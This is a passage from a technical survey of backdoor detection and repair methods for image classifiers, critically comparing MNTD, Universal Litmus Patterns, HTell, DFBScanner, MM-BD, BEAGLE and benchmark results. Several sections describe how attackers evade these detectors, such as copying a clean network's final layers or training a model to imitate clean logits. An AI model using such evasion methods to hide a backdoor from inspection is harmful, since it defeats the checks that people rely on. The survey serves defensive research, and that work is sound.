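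DISTIL doesn't use a formula for the trigger, but in effect assumes that the generator can produce the trigger, or at least something that activates the same backdoor. This seems reasonable for visible patterns and objects. It is more doubtful for a chessboard that changes pixels by 2/255, because compression may discard such faint detail, and for a warp, which bends the existing image instead of adding a pattern to it.

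## Detectors trained on example models or reading the weights

The detectors described so far are each based on a theory of what a backdoor does to a network, such as creating a shortcut or enlarging a margin. A defender can instead train many example networks, plant backdoors in some of them, and use a learning algorithm to identify how the two groups differ. This approach requires no formula for the trigger, but the defender has to decide which attacks to include in the examples.

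### MNTD: a classifier whose inputs are networks

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection, or MNTD, which some later comparisons call META. It works as follows:

1. Train a set of clean "shadow models" for the same task as the suspect network, each from different random starting weights.
2. Train a second set with backdoors. For each one, draw the settings of the attack at random from a broad distribution and poison the training data accordingly. Xu and colleagues call this "jumbo learning".
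3. Feed the same ten inputs, called queries, to every shadow model and join the output probabilities into one list. With ten classes, each model yields 100 numbers. Train a classifier to tell from these numbers whether a model has a backdoor, and adjust the queries at the same time to make the two groups easier to separate.
4. Feed the finished queries to the suspect network and let the classifier score its outputs.

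Tuning the queries requires gradients only through the defender's shadow models. The suspect network just has to return probabilities for ten inputs, so MNTD also works on a model on someone else's server. The defender needs some clean data to train the shadow models, though these models can be much less accurate than the suspect network. In the experiments, the defender had 2 percent as much data as the attacker used for training.

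Unlike Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, MNTD doesn't need most classes to be clean, because it compares a network with other networks. Xu and colleagues list all-to-all attacks and two-class models among the cases it can handle. They tested it on images, speech, tabular data and text, against attacks that included patches, blended triggers and two methods that modify a trained model. The average AUC was 97 percent.

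An attacker who knows the detector can train a network to fool it. Xu and colleagues therefore choose part of the detector at random when the inspection begins and train the rest to fit, so the attacker can't prepare for the exact detector. Against attackers who knew everything else about the system, this version had an AUC of about 90 percent.

### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, had published a very similar idea a few months earlier. They search for M images z₁, …, z_M and a classifier h that minimize

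Σₙ L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ)

Here fₙ(zₘ) contains the logits of the nth example network on the mth image, and cₙ indicates whether that network has a backdoor. The loss L is small when the classifier gives the right answer. The penalty R sums the differences between neighboring pixels, which keeps the images smooth.

About 2,000 networks were trained for each of four datasets, half of them with a one-to-one backdoor. The detector's AUC was close to 1 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on traffic signs and 0.94 on a 200-class dataset. Optimizing the images mattered most when the backdoor was subtle. With one poisoned image for every 100 clean ones, the optimized patterns still scored above 95 percent on handwritten digits, while random noise images fell to almost 60 percent.

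Kolouri and colleagues tested the detector on triggers it had not seen in training, using ten triggers for the training networks and another ten for the test networks. But all 20 were small patches, 5 by 5 pixels on three of the datasets and 7 by 7 on the fourth. The results show that the detector can recognize a new patch after training on other patches of the same size, but they provide little evidence that it can recognize warps or color filters. MNTD uses a wider range of example attacks.

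### What the examples assume

MNTD's assumption about attacks is contained in its training examples. Its classifier learns to recognize what shadow models with backdoors have in common, and those models all come from a distribution that someone had to specify. Xu and colleagues write that MNTD makes no assumption about the attack strategy, and the detector does not contain a trigger formula, unlike Neural Cleanse, which expresses its assumption as an equation.

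Training a detector on example attacks is more flexible than searching for triggers. A defender who learns of a new attack can add it to the examples without inventing a new search method, and the detector can catch a backdoor that doesn't exactly match any example if it affects the outputs in a similar way. Xu and colleagues report that MNTD also detects attacks outside its training distribution. They also tried to do without example attacks by training a classifier only on clean shadow models and treating anything unusual as a backdoor. This sometimes worked well, but in other cases they couldn't train a useful classifier.

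In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) place MNTD among the detectors that rely heavily on known attack types, and describe their own detector as "attack-agnostic". The distinction is less clear than that, because they also used hundreds of backdoored networks to set up their detector.

### Statistics of the weights

Planting a backdoor usually changes a network's weights, so a defender can look for traces there without running the network. Reese and colleagues describe several such methods from the TrojAI program. The simplest computes summary statistics for each layer, or for each channel within a layer. These include the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the weights, how lopsided or heavy-tailed their distribution is, and several matrix norms. Singular values, which measure how strongly a layer's weight matrix can stretch its input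 in different directions, describe the weights' combined effect. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns from labeled networks which combinations of statistics indicate a backdoor.

Summary statistics also don't depend on the order of the neurons in a hidden layer. If an attacker swaps two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same outputs, but many weights change position, which can mislead a detector that reads them one by one. The mean, maximum and singular values of the layer's weights stay the same. Another TrojAI method, linear weight analysis, solves the problem by sorting the weights. It also subtracts the weights of a reference model, so that the classifier's input mostly reflects what is specific to the suspect model. This presumably helps most if both networks started from the same pre-trained weights.

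These methods depend on reference models even more than MNTD does, because the normal range of a weight statistic varies with the architecture and the task. TrojAI tested detectors in a series of rounds, each with its own set of models. Across seven rounds, the AUC of the summary-statistics method ranged from 0.72 to 0.99.

Reese and colleagues found that detection became less accurate as networks grew. They explain that a large network can spread a backdoor across many tiny weight changes, while a small one needs larger changes to individual weights. For example, suppose a trigger shifts each of n internal features up or down by 1 and has to raise the target's logit by 10. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each weight has to move by 10/n, which is 0.1 with 100 features and 0.001 with 10,000.

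Ordinary weights also tend to be smaller in wider layers. If their standard deviation is 1/√n in a layer of width n, it falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as n grows from 100 to 10,000. The backdoor's change to each weight shrinks faster, from one standard deviation to a tenth of one. A defender who knew which weights had gone up and which had gone down could add up the small changes and still find the backdoor. But the pattern of increases and decreases depends on the unknown trigger, and in a plain average they largely cancel out.

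The difficulty of the task also matters. A network that needs its full capacity for its ordinary task has little room for a backdoor, while a very large network with an easy task has many spare weights. Reese and colleagues warn against reading too much into the trend, because larger networks also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples, and because different architectures are hard to compare.

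### FreeEagle and two faster detectors

Some recent detectors are "data-free", meaning they need no images. FreeEagle (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ignores roughly the first half of the feature-extraction layers. For each class, it searches for artificial internal features that maximize the class's logit when passed through the remaining layers, then flags any class whose maximized logit is an outlier. This resembles MM-BD, except that the search starts in the middle of the network.

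FreeEagle did poorly in a later comparison. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* tested it on 1,350 networks with backdoors from ten attacks, including warping and sample-specific triggers. FreeEagle detected 35.0 percent of them and flagged 12.5 percent of 232 clean networks, taking about nine minutes per network. The test of Yu and colleagues gave similar rates of 37.9 and 12.4 percent. The two tests aren't independent, since Yu led both projects, and each project promotes a competing detector. They did adjust FreeEagle's threshold for each combination of dataset and architecture.

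The first of these competing detectors, HTell, examines only the head, the last part of the network, which converts internal features into logits. It feeds the head random numbers in place of real features and records which classes the head favors. A trigger shifts an image's features in some direction, and the backdoored network has to classify the result as the target class whatever the image shows. Training a backdoor therefore tends to enlarge the target class's region of feature space, so random points are more likely to land in it.

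HTell first passes 32 noise images through the network to find the range of its features. If the features are never negative, HTell draws random features uniformly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it usually draws them from a normal distribution centered on zero. It then averages each class's probability over all the random features, or uses a related statistic for some architectures, and flags the network if the highest value exceeds a threshold. In one test with ten classes, the threshold was 0.179, while an equal split would give each class 0.1.

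DFBScanner, a detector by Yu and colleagues, reads only the weights of the final layer. An earlier method looked for the class with the highest average weight, but Yu and colleagues found that attacks leave different traces. In one network with a blended trigger, for example, the target class had an ordinary average weight but the highest bias (the constant added to a class's logit). DFBScanner therefore selects from 62 indicators based on quantities such as the mean, spread and size of each class's weights. It combines the selected indicators into one score per class and compares the resulting profile with the average profile of clean networks.

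Both detectors did well on attacks that used several injection routes:

| Injection route | HTell: detected | HTell: false alarms | DFBScanner: detected | DFBScanner: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data or altered training code | 99.0% | 2.1% | 97.2% | 4.2% |
| Direct editing of weights | 64 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Flipping single bits of stored weights | 39 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
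| Backdoor in a pre-trained feature extractor | 119 of 120 | 0 of 60 | not tested | not tested |

Yu and colleagues highlight a false alarm rate of 0.95 percent for DFBScanner, but that figure comes from a smaller test with two false alarms on 210 clean networks. The 4.2 percent in the table is the rate across all 382.

HTell took about 13 milliseconds per network on a graphics card, and DFBScanner took about 1 millisecond on an ordinary processor. These speeds would make it practical to scan every model on a sharing platform. DFBScanner seems less affected by network size than the TrojAI methods, since it reads a single layer. It found 97 percent of backdoors in a large vision transformer but only 66 percent in a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

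The defender needs example networks, but no images, to use either detector. HTell's thresholds and other settings came from 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks, and DFBScanner's from 160 clean and 864 backdoored ones. The main tests therefore mostly show that the detectors recognize familiar attacks in newly trained networks of familiar architectures. Two other results suggest that they can also detect unfamiliar attacks. When Yu and colleagues left a random half of the attacks out of the setup for each architecture and dataset, DFBScanner's detection rate fell by no more than three percentage points. HTell detected all the directly edited networks with the settings from its main test.

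All-to-all and clean-label attacks may not make one class stand out, so for these HTell compares the responses of all classes with the average responses of clean networks for the same task. This test detected 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors, with false alarms on eight of 210 clean networks, and 86 of 88 clean-label backdoors, with false alarms on three of 30 clean networks.

An attacker who controls training can evade both HTell and DFBScanner by taking the final layers from a clean network and training only the earlier ones to respond to the trigger. The part of the network that the detectors inspect is then the same as in a clean network. Under this attack, HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 percent on traffic signs, and DFBScanner's fell to 11.7 and 2.5 percent. In the HTell experiments, the evasion reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point,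 so a user would have little reason to suspect the network.

Inserting the random features one block earlier raised HTell's detection rate again to about 90 percent on both datasets. The paper gives no false alarm rate for this change. An attacker could keep the earlier block fixed too, and although each additional fixed block leaves less of the network in which to plant the backdoor, it is unknown how many blocks an attacker could keep fixed and still succeed.

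### Semantic backdoors

In a *semantic* backdoor, the trigger is a kind of content, such as a green car or a particular landmark, so the attacker doesn't need to add anything to an image. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) planted such backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks by adding pictures from an unrelated category to the training images of one class. One network, trained with fruit and vegetables labeled as "horse", still classified the ten ordinary classes correctly but also classified pictures of fruit as horses.

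The formulas for patches, blends and additive triggers describe a change from a clean image x to a triggered image x′. This backdoor involves no such change, because a photograph of an apple isn't an altered photograph of a ship. A search for a small change that makes the model classify ships as horses may find nothing unusual, even though the backdoor works on about 90 percent of the intended pictures.

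Berta and colleagues detect backdoors by comparing whole networks. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority secretly orders a network from a company that trains models for customers. The authority supplies the training data and knows the training procedure, so it can train its own reference networks, 14 clean and 14 with semantic backdoors. It feeds the same images to the delivered network and each clean reference and calculates the cosine distance between their logits, which is zero when the logits have the same proportions. The distance between two networks is the standard deviation of these cosine distances over all images. If the median distance to the clean references is above a threshold determined from all 28 reference networks, the authority concludes that the company planted a backdoor.

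Berta and colleagues report Youden's J, which is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1. Random guessing scores 0 on average and perfect detection scores 1. The table compares their method, run on ordinary test images, with K-Arm and Ex-Ray. Ex-Ray is an inversion method that checks whether a recovered trigger merely imitates a class's natural features. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes. In adversarial training, the network learns from images altered to mislead it.

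| Networks | Distance to clean networks | K-Arm | Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.36 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 1.00 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Imagenette, ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Imagenette, adversarial training | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

With 28 networks, a J of 0.86 means the method classified 26 correctly. K-Arm's failure is unsurprising, since it looks for small triggers. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Berta and colleagues chose its distance measure after trying many combinations on these same networks. They also didn't test MM-BD, which searches over every permitted image and could in principle find something like fruit.

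A company that knows the test can train its backdoored network to imitate a clean network's logits on ordinary images. To counter this, Berta and colleagues generate images that the suspect network confidently assigns to a class but whose internal features differ from those of real members of that class. For the network with the fruit backdoor, some of the generated "horses" looked like fruit. This is also a form of inversion, but it reconstructs a whole image rather than a change to an existing image.

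They tested this on 25 clean and 25 backdoored Imagenette networks, including 15 trained to evade the test. With 180 reference networks, J was 0.72 for the generated images and 0.48 for ordinary test images. Universal Litmus Patterns, trained on the same 180 networks, scored 0.28. This may be because the method normally learns from a thousand or more networks, and because two semantic backdoors have much less in common than two small patches. Berta and colleagues instead attribute the score to the method assuming the same trigger in training and testing, but Kolouri and colleagues had deliberately used different ones.

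The generated images worked poorly on a face-recognition task with 100 people, where J was 0.07, compared with 0.71 for the original training images. Training the reference networks also takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training a single model. The authority has to know the data and the training procedure, so the method can't be used on a downloaded network of unknown origin.

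## Testing detectors on triggers they were not designed for

Researchers usually test a new detector on the kinds of attack they had in mind when they built it. A defender doesn't know which trigger an attacker chose, so it matters how well a detector works when its assumptions are wrong. In their work on MM-BD, Wang, Xiang and colleagues ran seven detectors on the same backdoored networks, using triggers that match the assumptions of some detectors but not others.

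### Seven detectors and five triggers

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 networks with the ResNet-18 architecture and five triggers:

- *Chessboard*: brightens half the pixels by 3/255.
- *One pixel*: brightens a single pixel by 75/255.
- *Noise patch*: replaces a 3 by 3 square with random colors. The paper calls this trigger "BadNet".
- *One-color patch*: replaces a 3 by 3 square with a single color.
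- *Blended patch*: mixes a 3 by 3 noise patch into the image with α = 0.2.

The chessboard and the single pixel are additive triggers. For each of the five triggers, Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained one group of networks with a single source class and another with all nine non-target classes as sources. They poisoned between 500 and 2,000 images per network. In each group, the average ASR was at least 91 percent, and the average clean accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of that of clean networks.

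They compared MM-BD with Neural Cleanse, TABOR, ABS, PT-RED, META (another name for MNTD) and TND, an inversion method from 2020. They also combined PT-RED with ABS, reporting a backdoor if either method did. A detection counted only if the detector also identified the correct target class. The table shows the percentage of networks that each detector classified correctly. For each trigger, the number before the slash is for one source class and the number after it is for nine.

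| Detector | Chessboard | One pixel | Noise patch | One-color patch | Blended patch | Clean networks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 67 / 100 | 57 / 37 | 93 / 97 | 90 / 77 | 37 / 33 | 57 |
| TABOR | 70 / 93 | 73 / 93 | 63 / 73 | 27 / 67 | 73 / 87 | 70 |
| ABS | 27 / 67 | 67 / 80 | 47 / 97 | 73 / 47 | 80 / 90 | 93 |
| META | 77 / 60 | 10 / 7 | 83 / 83 | 30 / 30 | 77 / 87 | 73 |
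| TND | 10 / 27 | 47 / 83 | 20 / 33 | 7 / 3 | 40 / 57 | 50 |
| PT-RED | 100 / 97 | 93 / 100 | 23 / 13 | 17 / 23 | 47 / 63 | 77 |
| PT-RED or ABS | 100 / 100 | 93 / 100 | 57 / 97 | 77 / 57 | 87 / 97 | 67 |
| MM-BD | 87 / 90 | 83 / 100 | 90 / 100 | 77 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 87 |

The mismatch is clearest for PT-RED, which searches for an additive trigger. It detected 97 to 100 percent of chessboard triggers but only 13 to 23 percent of noise-patch triggers. META, which learned from example networks with patch and blended triggers, detected only 7 to 10 percent of single-pixel triggers. With nine source classes, Neural Cleanse detected 97 percent of noise-patch triggers but only 37 percent of single-pixel triggers. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute all these failures to a difference between the assumed trigger and the real one.

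### Results that the assumed form doesn't explain

Neural Cleanse detected every nine-source attack that used a chessboard trigger but only 33 percent of those that used a blended patch, although its mask formula can represent blending exactly. Wang, Xiang and colleagues mention the chessboard result in a footnote and say earlier work had found the same, but they don't explain it or discuss the failure on blended patches. The chessboard result is less surprising, since a very faint mask can roughly imitate an additive pattern.

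Neural Cleanse looks for unusually small masks, so the blended patch should be easy for it. A mask of 0.2 over nine pixels adds up to 1.8, compared with 9 for the noise patch. Yet it did poorly on the blended patch, and also on the single pixel, which it could imitate with a mask of at most 1. TABOR detected 87 percent of nine-source blended patches and 93 percent of nine-source single pixels using the same formula with added penalties, so the formula is not the obstacle. Neural Cleanse's optimizer may tend to miss such small masks, but the paper doesn't test this.

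The explanation also fits ABS's results poorly. Wang, Xiang and colleagues write that ABS doesn't address additive triggers, but it detected 67 and 80 percent of single-pixel triggers, compared with 47 percent of single-source noise patches.

Averaging the rates over all the groups of each kind shows how much the form of the trigger mattered:

| Detector | Patches and blends detected | Additive triggers detected | Clean networks flagged | Time |
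|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 71% | 65% | 43% | 308 s |
| TABOR | 65% | 83% | 30% | 58 s |
| ABS | 72% | 60% | 7% | 50 s |
| META | 65% | 38% | 27% | 32 hours |
| TND | 27% | 42% | 50% | 592 s |
| PT-RED | 31% | 98% | 23% | 343 s |
| PT-RED or ABS | 78% | 98% | 33% | about 393 s |
| MM-BD | 92% | 90% | 13% | 27 s |

PT-RED's performance depends heavily on the form of the trigger, and META's does to a lesser extent. For Neural Cleanse and ABS, the average difference is small. TABOR did better on additive triggers, which its formula doesn't describe, than on patches and blends, which its formula does describe. Except for PT-RED, then, a detector's formula is a poor guide to which of these triggers it will miss.

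The number of source classes is also a poor predictor of detection. Neural Cleanse, TABOR, ABS and TND all assume that every class except the target is a source, so they should do worse when there is only one. ABS did detect far fewer noise patches with one source class than with nine, but Neural Cleanse and ABS both detected more one-color patches when there was only one source.

Results also changed with the dataset. On German traffic signs, Neural Cleanse detected 20 percent of one-color patches, although it had detected a white square in traffic-sign images in its original evaluation. The later test used a different architecture and gave Neural Cleanse one clean image per class, and either change may have affected the result.

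### Detection rates and false alarms

A high detection rate is of little use if the detector also flags many clean networks. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 43 percent of the clean networks, and MM-BD flagged 13 percent. ABS had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 7 percent, but missed about a third of the backdoors.

Together, PT-RED and ABS detected 86 percent of all backdoored networks, close to MM-BD's 91 percent, but they also flagged a third of the clean ones. Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, is 0.53 for the pair, compared with 0.61 for ABS alone and 0.78 for MM-BD. By this measure, the pair did worse than ABS alone because adding PT-RED raised the false-positive rate more than the detection rate.

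The cost of false alarms depends on how many networks have backdoors. If 50 out of 1,000 networks did, these rates would give the following results:

- PT-RED or ABS: 43 backdoors found and 317 false alarms.
- MM-BD: 46 backdoors found and 127 false alarms.
- ABS alone: 34 backdoors found and 63 false alarms.

*Isolate Trigger* (2025), which presents a rival inversion method, argues that missing a backdoor is far worse than raising a false alarm. That is reasonable for someone about to install a single network in a car. But a model-sharing platform would have to investigate several hundred alarms to find a few dozen backdoors, and might soon stop investigating.

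The differences in running time were larger on networks with 200 classes. ABS took 14 minutes per network, Neural Cleanse about three hours and TND almost 15 hours, compared with about eight minutes for MM-BD. META takes 32 hours, mostly to train its example networks once, after which each inspection takes almost no time. MM-BD could check about 4,200 CIFAR-10 networks in the time META needs for this training. META could therefore be faster overall for someone who inspects very many networks for the same task, but a defender with a single model would still need the full training time.

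### How reliable the comparison is

MM-BD's inventors ran this comparison, which is a reason for caution. But Xiang, Miller and Kesidis also invented PT-RED, so they had little reason to make it look bad. The comparison also gave the other detectors an advantage by using the threshold that maximized each one's performance, while keeping MM-BD's threshold fixed at 0.05. A defender with a single suspicious network can't tune a threshold this way.

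It is unclear how much tuning they did. Elsewhere in the paper they write that Neural Cleanse, TABOR and PT-RED use the same 5 percent significance level as MM-BD, and they don't define the "performance" they maximized. If they maximized only the detection rate, that would help explain why the older methods flagged so many clean networks.

The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the experiment. The text describes ten attacks per group, with one network for each, but the caption of the results table gives 30 networks per group. The percentages fit 30, since 56.7 percent is 17 out of 30 and can't come from ten networks. An appendix reports results out of ten for two other datasets, so perhaps the experiment was enlarged and the text wasn't updated.

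Even with 30 networks, the rates are very uncertain. The ± figure the paper prints next to each rate, as in 56.7 ± 49.6, is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome and doesn't show how precise the rate is. If a detector is correct on 17 of 30 networks, its true rate could plausibly lie between 39 and 73 percent. Chance could therefore explain small differences between detectors, but not a gap as large as PT-RED's.

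PT-RED flagged seven of the 30 clean networks and ABS flagged two, so together they can have flagged at most nine. The reported combined rate corresponds to ten, which can't be right if all the detectors were tested on the same networks in the same runs. The error is small, but it is one more reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

The choice of triggers is a bigger limitation, because all five are fixed patterns in a fixed position. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested warping and sample-specific triggers only on MM-BD, so the experiment doesn't compare the detectors on the triggers that a pixel search is least able to represent. To save computing time, they compared the detectors on the other datasets using only some of the triggers, which they say they chose arbitrarily. The CIFAR-100 comparison omits the chessboard trigger, which MM-BD detected in only six of ten networks, according to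 the appendix.

### BEAGLE: learning the trigger's form from captured samples

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao et al., 2023) tested inversion on some of the triggers missing from the MM-BD comparison. For each of five triggers, it measured the share of 40 networks, 20 backdoored and 20 clean, that each method classified correctly. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 0.50.

| Method | Patch, all classes | Patch, one source class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | Warping |
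|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| ABS, set for patches | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| ABS, set for filters | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| BEAGLE | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Nashville and Toaster are photo filters. ABS has a setting for filters that searches for a linear change in color values, which describes Nashville well but not Toaster. The assumed form explains these results much better than it explains those in the MM-BD experiment, perhaps because filters and warps differ more from any patch than a chessboard does. Four of the inventors of ABS worked on BEAGLE, so careless use of ABS by rivals does not explain these results.

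A defender could try several settings in turn, as competitors in the TrojAI program did. Trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of that program's rounds, according to Reese and colleagues. A real attacker would not disclose details such as the type and size of the triggers, but Cheng and colleagues point out that the organizers had announced such details beforehand in the rounds that had finished when they wrote.

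BEAGLE gets these details from an attack that somebody has already noticed. It needs ten triggered images and 100 clean ones from each captured network, along with an image generator trained on similar pictures. It then works as follows:

1. Split each triggered image into an estimated clean image and an estimated trigger. The method starts with a rough trigger, removes it from the image, uses the generator to clean up the result, and then uses the cleaner image to improve the estimate of the trigger. The network must assign the estimated clean image to its true class, and the estimated trigger must also work on other clean images.
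2. Group similar triggers, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of properties such as their size and position.
3. Search for a trigger in a new network as other inversion methods do, but add a penalty if the trigger's properties fall outside the usual range.

The method describes a trigger either with Neural Cleanse's mask formula or as a transformation that computes each new pixel from a 3 by 3 neighborhood:

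x′(i, j) = Σ w_pq(i, j) · x(i + p, j + q) + b(i, j)

Here p and q run from −1 to 1, so every pixel has nine weights w and a constant b. A simple color filter needs only the central weight, but a warp also uses the surrounding weights because it moves content from one pixel to the next. Another penalty keeps the weights of nearby pixels similar.

For a property f with mean μ and standard deviation σ in the captured triggers, the penalty in step 3 is

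R(f) = 0 if f lies within about one σ of μ, and δ|f − μ| otherwise

The constant δ sets how severe the penalty is. In one set of TrojAI networks, the captured patches covered an average of 1,317 pixels with a standard deviation of 284, so the search could use any size from about 1,033 to 1,600 pixels without a penalty. Neural Cleanse's penalty always falls as the mask shrinks, while BEAGLE also penalizes masks that are too small.

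This reduced Neural Cleanse's false alarms but made it miss more backdoored networks. In the second round of TrojAI, the original version flagged 85 of 552 clean networks and missed 7 of 92 backdoored ones. With BEAGLE's penalties, it flagged 21 and missed 16. Cheng and colleagues report this as a rise in accuracy from 0.857 to 0.943, but accuracy is misleading here because a detector that never raised an alarm would also have scored 0.857. *Isolate Trigger* notes a similar problem with tests that count classes instead of networks. Few classes are targets, so a method can miss many of them and still have high accuracy.

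The improvement was largest for triggers far from what ABS assumes. On CIFAR-10, the original ABS missed 29 of 30 networks whose trigger was a wave pattern across the whole image, and 25 of 30 with a warping trigger. With BEAGLE's penalties, it missed five networks with the wave trigger and three with the warping trigger, and in both cases it flagged one of 30 clean networks. *Isolate Trigger* also reports that some established inversion methods did poorly on wave patterns.

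Cheng and colleagues attribute the original failures to where the gradients lead the optimizer. If only a small, isolated region of possible inputs activates the backdoor, the gradients at a clean image may lead instead to the much larger region of ordinary images of the target class, so the search ends with a large trigger that looks no different from natural features. The added penalties change the optimization problem so that the gradients lead to triggers like the captured ones.

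BEAGLE's flexible transformation formula also increases the risk of false alarms. ABS reports a backdoor if the recovered trigger works on at least 88 percent of the test images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with warping, the triggers ABS recovered from clean networks worked on an average of 20 percent of images before it used BEAGLE's formula and 80 percent after. With the same formula, triggers from backdoored networks worked on 94 percent. The two groups were still mostly separate, but the safety margin was small.

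BEAGLE doesn't solve the problem of an unknown trigger. Cheng and colleagues tested three of its detectors on 20 networks with warping triggers. The patch detector identified none of the networks, the filter detector identified two, and the detector built from captured warps identified 18. In the other experiments, the captured samples included every type of trigger in the test. The method could help a company respond after the first attack of a new kind, but it doesn't protect the first victim.

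### What researchers test and what they leave out

The tests in these two papers are broader than usual. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), examined how researchers had evaluated the defenses in 183 papers, almost all from nine leading conferences on AI and security. These papers cover all kinds of backdoor defenses, and nearly 60 percent propose one that works after training.

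More than 73 percent of the defenses had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Only about 20 percent had been tested on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and over a million photographs. Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that the 73 percent used *only* the two small datasets, a much stronger claim that their introduction doesn't make.

Most of the 183 papers tested one to five attacks, usually with visible patches or blends and false labels. The newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. Researchers rarely tested clean-label attacks, and only nine papers measured how hard an attack was to notice. Most papers also didn't discuss how the defense affects a clean model, including how often it raises a false alarm.

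About 58 percent of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defense (67 percent at security conferences and 55 percent at AI conferences). This doesn't fit the claim in the introduction that researchers "almost never" test adaptive attackers. But a paper counts toward the 58 percent even if its adaptive attack is weak, so the figure doesn't show that most defenses were seriously tested.

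Around 80 percent of the papers came with code, but only about 5 percent reported running time. When Abad and colleagues ran defenses themselves, many runs on ImageNet-1K hit a time limit of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

### Default settings and repeated runs

Abad and colleagues tested five attacks on three datasets and four architectures, including a vision transformer. They report 15 defenses in some places and 16 in others. The 2,798 successful runs, not counting those of Neural Cleanse and UNICORN, took more than 170 days of computing time.

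Abad and colleagues kept the default settings in each defense's published code, whereas Wang, Xiang and colleagues tuned the older detectors. Abad and colleagues concede that using the defaults probably makes several defenses look worse than they could be. But it is closer to the situation of a real defender, who doesn't know the attack and has nothing to tune on. Abad and colleagues recommend that future comparisons either use default settings for every method or put the same effort into tuning each one.

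With default settings, many defenses worked on one dataset and failed on another. Abad and colleagues measured this inconsistency as the average distance between a defense's remaining ASR on each dataset and its mean across datasets. A defense that left ASRs of 5, 20 and 95 percent on three datasets would have a mean of 40 percent and an average distance of about 37 points. Three defenses scored close to zero, but two of them had reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet-1K images to almost nothing, and the third failed on that dataset altogether.

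Results also varied between runs of the same experiment. Abad and colleagues ran one setup ten times, with a patch trigger on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 percent of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy hardly changed for most defenses, but the attack success rate after defense varied widely for more than half of them. A single run could therefore make such a defense look either good or useless.

Most of these defenses try to filter out poisoned data or repair the network, so we can learn little about detectors from the results. In a smaller experiment, Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and checked whether Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN identified them. They classify these three detectors as inspecting a network's parameters instead of its inputs. All three detected patch triggers in several architectures, but missed a clean-label attack called Narcissus when it succeeded. The detectors worked slightly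 better on ResNet-18, the architecture that researchers test most, than on the others.

Abad and colleagues don't mention testing any clean networks in this experiment, so it provides no false alarm rates. The results are hard to interpret without them, because Neural Cleanse flagged 43 percent of clean networks in the MM-BD comparison. The researchers also didn't test MM-BD or PT-RED, so their results can't confirm or contradict the largest differences in that comparison.

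The benchmark *BackdoorBench* (2024) runs attacks and defenses in a common framework, because differences in experimental setup had made earlier comparisons unfair. It covers 12 attacks, 16 defenses, five poisoning rates, four models and four datasets, and reports 11,492 of the 15,360 possible evaluations. Abad and colleagues criticize it for covering only 12 defenses under limited threat models, but that count may refer to an earlier version.

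BackdoorBench publishes its code and a collection of trained networks. The benchmark's size alone doesn't settle how trigger inversion compares with agnostic detection, but researchers could investigate this by running MM-BD, PT-RED and Neural Cleanse on the published networks, which none of the methods' inventors trained. They would need to add enough clean networks to measure false alarms.

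## Removing a backdoor with and without a recovered trigger

A repair should make a backdoored network classify triggered images correctly without losing much accuracy on clean ones. Experimenters often check only whether the attack success rate (ASR) has fallen, which is a weaker standard. Suppose a backdoor makes a network classify triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. If the repaired network classifies them all as warning signs, its ASR is zero, but it's still dangerous.

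Trigger inversion gives the user an estimated trigger to use when retraining the model. MM-BD identifies only a suspected target class, so its user needs a repair method that doesn't require the trigger.

### Retraining against the recovered trigger

Neural Cleanse repairs the network by reversing the attacker's training method. The defender adds the recovered trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and briefly trains the network further on them (*fine-tuning*) so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

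The attacker's trigger may still work if the recovered one activates the backdoor less strongly, as it did in the Trojan Attack network with the square trigger. The defender also has to pick the candidate trigger for the right class.

### Four repairs that don't need the trigger

Agnostic repairs rely on assumptions about how the network stores the backdoor or how the backdoor can be unlearned, but not about the trigger's form.

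*Fine-Pruning* (2018) assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that are idle on clean images. It removes the least active neurons until clean accuracy falls by a set amount, then fine-tunes the network to recover that accuracy. Gu and colleagues found some evidence for the assumption in their traffic-sign network, which had neurons that responded only to the trigger. But a network can also use the same neurons for the backdoor and for clean images, and Fine-Pruning would then leave them in place.

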